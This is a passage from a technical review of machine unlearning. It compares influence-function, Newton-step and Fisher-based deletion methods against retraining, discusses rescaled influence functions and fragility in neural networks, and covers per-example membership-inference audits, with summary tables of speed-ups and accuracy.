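Random deletions were an easy test, because the retrained models kept their test accuracy with half of the data deleted and lost it only after more than 90% was gone. Accuracy fell much sooner when all the deletions came from one class, and soonest when the examples with the largest feature vectors were deleted first. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared the methods on this worst case, deleting enough data to lower the retrained model's accuracy by 1%, 5% or 10%. For a classifier of handwritten 3s and 8s, this meant deleting 20%,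 30% or 37.5% of the images.

The next table gives the largest speed-up over retraining for the largest deletions, at a noise setting of σ = 1. A value below 1 means the update took longer than retraining.

| Dataset | Features | Training examples | Influence | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 versus 8 | 784 | 11,982 | 168× | 9× |
| MNIST, ten digits | 784 | 60,000 | 29× | 8.5× |
| CIFAR-10, cats versus ships | 3,072 | 20,000 | 20× | 0.4× |
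| Epsilon, a benchmark dataset | 2,000 | 400,000 | 2.5× | 1.3× |

Fisher is slower mainly because its noise requires raising a matrix to the power −1/4. This normally requires all the matrix's eigenvectors, which take much longer to compute than one Newton step. Without noise, the two methods ran at similar speeds. On two datasets with only 54 and 28 features, they were nearly 200 and 50 times faster than retraining, while DeltaGrad was slower than retraining. With n examples and d features, forming the Hessian takes order d²n operations and one pass of gradient descent takes order dn, so the Newton step loses its advantage as the number of features grows. On the two datasets with the most features, DeltaGrad was 2.9 and 2.5 times faster than retraining, about level with the Newton methods.

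Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared each unlearned model with a retrained one by their accuracy on the deleted examples. They divided the difference between the two accuracies by their sum, so 81% against 60% gives a disparity of 15%. The Fisher method came closest to retraining overall. At σ = 1, its disparity was between 0.02% and 3% on five datasets and 15% on the sixth. One likely reason is that it recomputes the gradient on the retained data, so it also corrects for any gradient remaining at the end of training.

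The disparity grew with the amount of data deleted. Splitting a deletion into eight batches and computing a new Hessian for each brought the models closer to the retrained ones but eliminated the time savings. The speed-up fell from 5 to 1.03 on the cats and ships and from 1.8 to 0.35 on Epsilon.

The noise comparison is harder to interpret because σ has a different meaning in each method. At σ = 100 on MNIST, the error in test accuracy relative to a noise-free model was about 19% for Influence, 40% for Fisher and 79% for DeltaGrad. In Influence, σ scales a random term in the total loss over all examples. With 60,000 examples and an average curvature of 0.01, a term of size 100 moves a weight by 100 / 600, or 0.17. In DeltaGrad, noise with the same σ moves the weight by about 100. Equal values of σ therefore mask residuals of very different sizes, and the figures don't show which kind of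 noise reduces accuracy least for the same protection.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis call a low disparity in accuracy "certifiability", but it isn't an (ε, δ) certificate. Enough noise also makes the disparity low, because both models then predict at random.

Measuring the disparity requires the retrained model, so they also propose a way to estimate it. The developer retrains once, for a large trial deletion, and records the ratio of the disparity to the drop in test accuracy. After later deletions, the developer multiplies the new drop by that ratio to estimate the disparity, and retrains when the estimate gets too high. For the 3s and 8s, the typical error of this estimate was about 0.4 percentage points. For the particle-physics dataset HIGGS, the mean squared error was 2,445, or a typical error of 49 points when the maximum disparity is 100.

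### Why influence functions underestimate

The plain influence function, which uses the Hessian of the full dataset, ranks removals well by their effect but underestimates how large those effects are. Koh and colleagues found this for 1,700 groups of examples per dataset. To try to make the estimates fail, they assembled groups of similar examples, for instance by shared feature values or by clustering, so that removing a group would change the model a lot.

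They could only partly explain the pattern. They proved that influence functions underestimate the effect in special cases, such as removing several copies of one example, but also constructed counterexamples showing that this doesn't hold in general. They left open why real datasets behaved so regularly.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, offer an answer. Deleting one example from a logistic regression lowers the Hessian by p(1 − p)·xxᵀ, where x is the example's input and p the model's predicted probability. The Sherman-Morrison formula then turns the Newton step for that example into the influence function times a single number:

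1 / (1 − h),  where h = p(1 − p) · xᵀH⁻¹x

Here h is the leverage of the removed example, the share of the curvature along its direction that comes from that example. In the coin example, each of the 100 tosses has a leverage of 0.01, so the factor is 1.01. Because the factor is never below 1, the influence function underestimates the effect of a removal.

Leverage also explains why the problem gets worse in large models. Without a penalty on large weights, the leverages of all n examples add up to the number of parameters, d, so their average is d/n. With 100 parameters and 100,000 examples, the average factor is about 1.001 and the correction is negligible. With four examples per parameter, the average leverage is 0.25 and the typical factor is about 1.33. A penalty lowers every leverage because it adds curvature that doesn't come from the examples.

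The rescaled influence function applies the factor to each example separately and adds up the results. The developer needs only one inverse Hessian for all deletion requests, as with the ordinary influence function. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested it with logistic regression on features from images, emails and sound recordings, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. The rescaled estimates agreed closely with the Newton step and, on most datasets, with retraining. The ordinary estimates were usually too small, and were as accurate as the rescaled ones only when the penalty was strong or there were many more examples than parameters.

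This limits how far we can rely on the good rankings that Koh and colleagues reported. If all examples have similar leverage, the influence function is wrong by a similar factor for each removal and still ranks the removals correctly, but if leverages differ, the ranking can be wrong. On a dataset of cat and dog pictures, Rubinstein and Hopkins found that the ordinary influence function misranked groups that had been selected in different ways, while the rescaled version ranked them correctly.

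The rescaled version still ignores how deleted examples affect each other's curvature. Removing 30 heads from the coin data gives it log-odds of −0.100, barely closer to the retrained value of −0.288 than the influence function's −0.095. Each toss has tiny leverage, but the 30 together held 30% of the curvature. The theorem behind the method excludes such cases because it assumes that different examples contribute curvature in nearly unrelated directions. Under that assumption, and for least squares on normally distributed inputs, the rescaled estimate stays close to the Newton step for up to about n/√d deletions, where n is the number of examples and d the number of parameters. The best earlier guarantee for ordinary influence functions stops at about n/d². With a million examples and 100 parameters, these limits are 100,000 and 100 deletions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

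A developer could therefore use the rescaled version for scattered deletion requests and keep the full Newton step for clusters of similar examples. Neither choice gives a certificate, because Rubinstein and Hopkins bound only the distance between their estimate and the Newton step. A certificate would also need a bound on the distance from the Newton step to the retrained model.

### What the estimates predict in neural networks

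The curvature estimates are much less dependable for neural networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, first trained a network to classify three species of iris, using one small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They ranked single deletions by their predicted effects and by their effects after retraining, then measured how well the two rankings agreed.

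The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Without weight decay, the network's Hessian had directions of zero curvature, so Basu and colleagues had to add damping of 0.001 to invert it. The predicted changes in the weights were then far from those retraining produced.

The estimates were also less accurate in larger networks. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the estimates became much worse in networks more than five layers deep. The largest curvature grew with depth. Basu and colleagues suggest that this is partly responsible, because higher curvature shortens the distance over which the quadratic approximation is reliable. Replacing the exact inverse with a sampled estimate made little difference in shallow networks and more in deep ones.

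Each of these correlations rests on at most 25 deletions, because the iris dataset has 150 flowers and the researchers ranked only the most influential sixth of the training examples. For their reference model, they continued training from the finished weights for 7,500 steps without the deleted example, instead of retraining from scratch. This favours methods that start from the same weights.

The effect of one deletion is also small compared with ordinary variation between training runs. Runs on the same data end at different weights because the starting weights and batch order are random. Suppose a deletion shifts some output by 0.01 on average, and the output varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. Comparing one run with the example to one run without it would then show almost nothing but noise. The shift would be twice its standard error only with about 800 runs of each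 kind.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that this noise accounts for many reported failures of influence functions. In their view, a method should predict how a deletion changes the whole distribution of trained models. They tested this on many networks trained to predict the strength of concrete. They corrected each network for a deleted set of examples, using those examples' accumulated effect on its training run. The corrections moved the networks' predictions closer to those of retrained networks, both on average and in the shape of the distribution.

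Noise can't explain the iris results, however, because Basu and colleagues trained on all the data at every step and restarted from the same weights, so neither the starting point nor the batch order could differ. Flat directions are a better explanation, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues' theory shows how they cause problems.

The theory tracks how sensitive the weights are to one example throughout the training run, using essentially the same recursion that Qiao and colleagues use for unlearning. If training settles at a local minimum and the learning rate shrinks suitably, this sensitivity converges to the influence function plus an extra part in the directions of zero curvature. The extra part depends on the history of the run, so it can't be determined from the Hessian at the end of training. The proof doesn't need a convex loss. The influence function in a network therefore describes how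 one run would have shifted within its own valley of the loss, but not the other valleys that a fresh run might reach.

In the concrete experiment, the correlation between the influence function's predictions and the step-by-step calculation rose to about 90% late in training. The extra part of the weight change hardly affected the network's outputs. The influence function is therefore good enough for predicting behaviour, but a certificate on the weights must also cover the extra part, because anyone who reads the weights can see it.

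A proof by Rubinstein and Hopkins about the Newton step has a similar gap. Earlier guarantees required the loss to curve upwards everywhere. Theirs requires this only near the point where the step lands, as long as the curvature changes slowly on the way there. The step then ends close to a local minimum of the loss on the retained data. For a convex model this minimum is the retrained model, but for a network, retraining may find a different one.

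The distributional view also matters for testing. In a small curve-fitting problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training example whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. An unlearning test that compares average accuracy would miss this change, but an attacker who knows how retrained models vary could use it.

### Errors on the forget set

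Many unlearning experiments report the error on the deleted examples, assuming that a higher error means more forgetting. The correct value is the error of a model retrained without them, which depends heavily on which examples were deleted. In *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, Becker and Liebig (2022) measured this error for a small network trained on 100 images of each handwritten digit. They deleted some or all of the 3s and compared retraining with their implementation of Fisher forgetting.

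| Share of the 3s deleted | Deleted images correct, retrained | Deleted images correct, Fisher forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 96% | 100% |
| 50% | 89% | 100% |
| 80% | 57% | 100% |
| All | 0% | 100% |

Fisher forgetting matches retraining perfectly in the first row of the table, but the other rows show that it had no effect on accuracy. A developer who tested only small deletions would have seen a perfect match even though the method left the classifier's behaviour unchanged.

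Becker and Liebig trace the failure to the published method's cap on extreme values in the Fisher approximation, which limits the noise on each weight. No noise setting they tried made the network forget. Golatkar and colleagues had reached 100% error on a deleted class with the same family of methods, so the result depends on the network and on implementation details that the formula leaves out.

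The paper's main purpose was to find a score that needs no retrained model. The score is one divided by the sum of the diagonal entries in the empirical Fisher matrix, computed on the deleted data. That sum equals the average squared length of the gradient on a deleted image. A network that fits the deleted images closely has small gradients on them and so a high score, which forgetting should lower.

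The score failed as a general test. Fisher forgetting lowered it slightly and made a membership attack less successful, although the network still recognised every 3. Becker and Liebig also tried amnesiac unlearning, which subtracts every saved training update whose batch contained a deleted image. With batches of 32 and a tenth of the images deleted, about 97% of the batches contain at least one deleted image. The method therefore undid almost all of the training, and accuracy on the retained images fell to 13%, but the score rose as more images were deleted. A small gradient can mean either that the network knows an image well or that it is back near its starting weights, where gradients happen to be small.

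The score is also unstable for a single image, with values ranging from 10⁻⁷ to 10¹³ across the trained networks. The paper concludes that different kinds of unlearning may need different tests.

### Attacks fitted to each example

After successful unlearning, a membership attack should do no better than guessing on the deleted examples, but an attack can also do badly because it is weak.

Many attacks apply one rule to every example, such as a threshold on the model's confidence. Suppose half of the deleted images are easy and half are hard. Models that never saw an easy image give it log-odds of about 4, and unlearned models give it about 5. For a hard image, the values are 0 and 1. All of these values vary between models with a standard deviation of 0.3. A single threshold can distinguish unlearned models from models that never saw the image on either the easy images or the hard ones,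 but not both, so its accuracy is at most about 73%. An attacker who uses a threshold of 4.5 for easy images and 0.5 for hard ones is right 95% of the time.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) measured this difference on real networks in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*. They trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and had each one unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images from one class. This produced 10,240 unlearned networks. They used half of these to build the attack and the other half as targets.

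For each image, they collected 128 networks that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it. They fitted a normal curve to the image's log-odds in each group. The attack assigns the target network to the group whose curve makes the network's log-odds for the image more likely.

Before unlearning, the general attack and the per-image attack were both right more than 78% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods, the general attack was right less than 55% of the time, which looks close to guessing. The per-image attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, so if the general attack were right 55% of the time, the per-image attack would be right 60% to 65% of the time.

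These percentages give lower bounds on ε. If an attack can tell unlearned from retrained models with accuracy a, no certificate with δ = 0 can hold for ε below ln(a / (1 − a)). An accuracy of 55% rules out values below 0.20, and 65% rules out values below 0.62. An audit therefore gives a lower bound on a method's leakage, and a better attack can only raise that bound. An upper bound requires a proof, which covers every attack, including those fitted to a single image.

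The averages also hid large differences between images. With every method tested, some deleted images were easier to identify after unlearning than before. After a method that raised the loss on the deleted images while lowering it on the retained ones, the attack's confidence also rose for nearly 70% of the retained images it was tested on. Hayes and colleagues suggest that extra training on the retained data makes the network memorise it more.

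They repeated the test on the language model PaLM 2, fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary prompts and 300 planted ones. The planted prompts contained random strings, invented private facts or false answers. When the developer tried to remove the private facts or the false answers by fine-tuning on the remaining data, the attack was still right at least 80% of the time. The comparison may somewhat overstate the attack's success, because the reference models had never seen any planted prompts, while each unlearned model had only one of the three kinds removed. Traces of the other two could have helped the attacker.

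Removing the random strings worked best after two passes over the data. By the tenth pass, the attack did as well as it had before unlearning, because the model now assigned those strings unusually low probabilities. The same overshoot affected Gu and colleagues' Fisher removal. Hayes and colleagues tried to prevent it in a variant that raised the loss on the strings directly. They left out each string once it was as unlikely as an unseen one, but training on the remaining strings kept lowering its probability, and the attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time.

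None of the methods in this study used curvature. In principle a Newton step has an advantage over them, because the Hessian gives each deletion its own step length and the developer doesn't have to decide when to stop. That advantage is smaller for methods that multiply the whole step by one tuned number, as SSSE and K-FADE do. A multiplier that suits the forget set on average will be too large for some examples and too small for others, and per-example attacks are designed to detect these errors.

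Even with an exact Hessian, a Newton step leaves more trace of some examples than of others. Guo and colleagues found that oddly shaped digits needed the longest updates, and the bound on the residual grows with the square of the update's length. The examples most exposed to an attacker are therefore likely to be the unusual ones, which have little effect on an average over all examples.

Membership attacks have already exposed problems in L-CODEC and in Thakur and colleagues' shortcut for related deletions. A per-example audit would need many retrained and unlearned networks for every method, which takes a lot of compute but is feasible for small image classifiers.

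### The methods side by side

The last column of this table shows how each method compared with retraining, where this has been measured. The figures come from different models, datasets and deletions, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Curvature | Computation | Noise | Guarantee | Compared with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Hessian of all the data | One inverse for all requests | None | None | Ranks removals well, underestimates their size |
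| Certified removal, Guo and colleagues | Exact Hessian of the retained data | 0.04 s, against 15.6 s for retraining on MNIST | Random term in the training loss | (ε, δ), convex loss | True residual far below the bound |
| Noisy Newton step, Sekhari and colleagues | Stored exact Hessian | New inverse per request, no retained data needed | Gaussian, on the weights | (ε, δ), strongly convex loss | Proved error of order m²/n² |
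| Two Newton steps, Zou and colleagues | Exact Hessian | Saves 50% to 90% of the steps, with one or two | Laplace, on the weights | δ = 0, on nearly all datasets of the assumed kind | Error fell as 1/n^1.5 in simulations |
| Sequential Newton steps | Exact, by conjugate gradients | One to three steps per deletion | Gaussian, on each released model | (ε, δ), per release or whole sequence | Loss gap fell as n^−1.4 or n^−0.9 |
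| Fisher forgetting | Diagonal Fisher | One gradient per image and label | Gaussian, larger in flat directions | Loose information bound | Test error 19.8%, against 14.6% |
| SSSE | Empirical Fisher in large blocks | One stored inverse | None | None | 87.9% of deleted faces' attributes correct, against 87.2% |
| Fisher removal, Gu and colleagues | Empirical Fisher, blocks of 48 weights | About 1/36 of retraining on medical text | None | None | 4 of 128 texts reproduced, against 0 |
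| L-CODEC | Hessian of selected weights | Order p³ for p weights | Gaussian, probably on selected weights only | (ε, δ) stated, with gaps in the proof | 88.2% of deleted images correct, against 82.7% |
| Damped Newton step, Zhang and colleagues | Damped Hessian, sampled | Over 10 times faster than retraining | Gaussian, on all the weights | (ε, δ), with assumed constants and a very large ε | 87.8% of deleted images correct, against 82.7% |
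| CureNewton, stochastic version | Hessian with adaptive damping | 36 s, against 61 s for retraining | None | None | 85.9% of deleted images correct, against 85.4% |
| Stored vectors, Qiao and colleagues | Hessian-vector products during training | One vector per example, computed in advance | Gaussian, on the weights | (ε, δ), under conditions networks are not known to meet | Test accuracy about 2 points lower |
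| Noisy fine-tuning, Koloskova and colleagues | None | 23 epochs, against 30, to reach 50% accuracy | Gaussian, at every noisy step | (ε, δ), for any network | Matched on accuracy, not on weights |
| SOUL | Diagonal estimate | About half an hour for 7 billion weights | None | None | Forget quality 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, where 1 is best |
| K-FADE | K-FAC or EK-FAC | One reusable fit of the factors | None | None | Forget quality 0.85, but retained overlap 0.52 against 0.98 |
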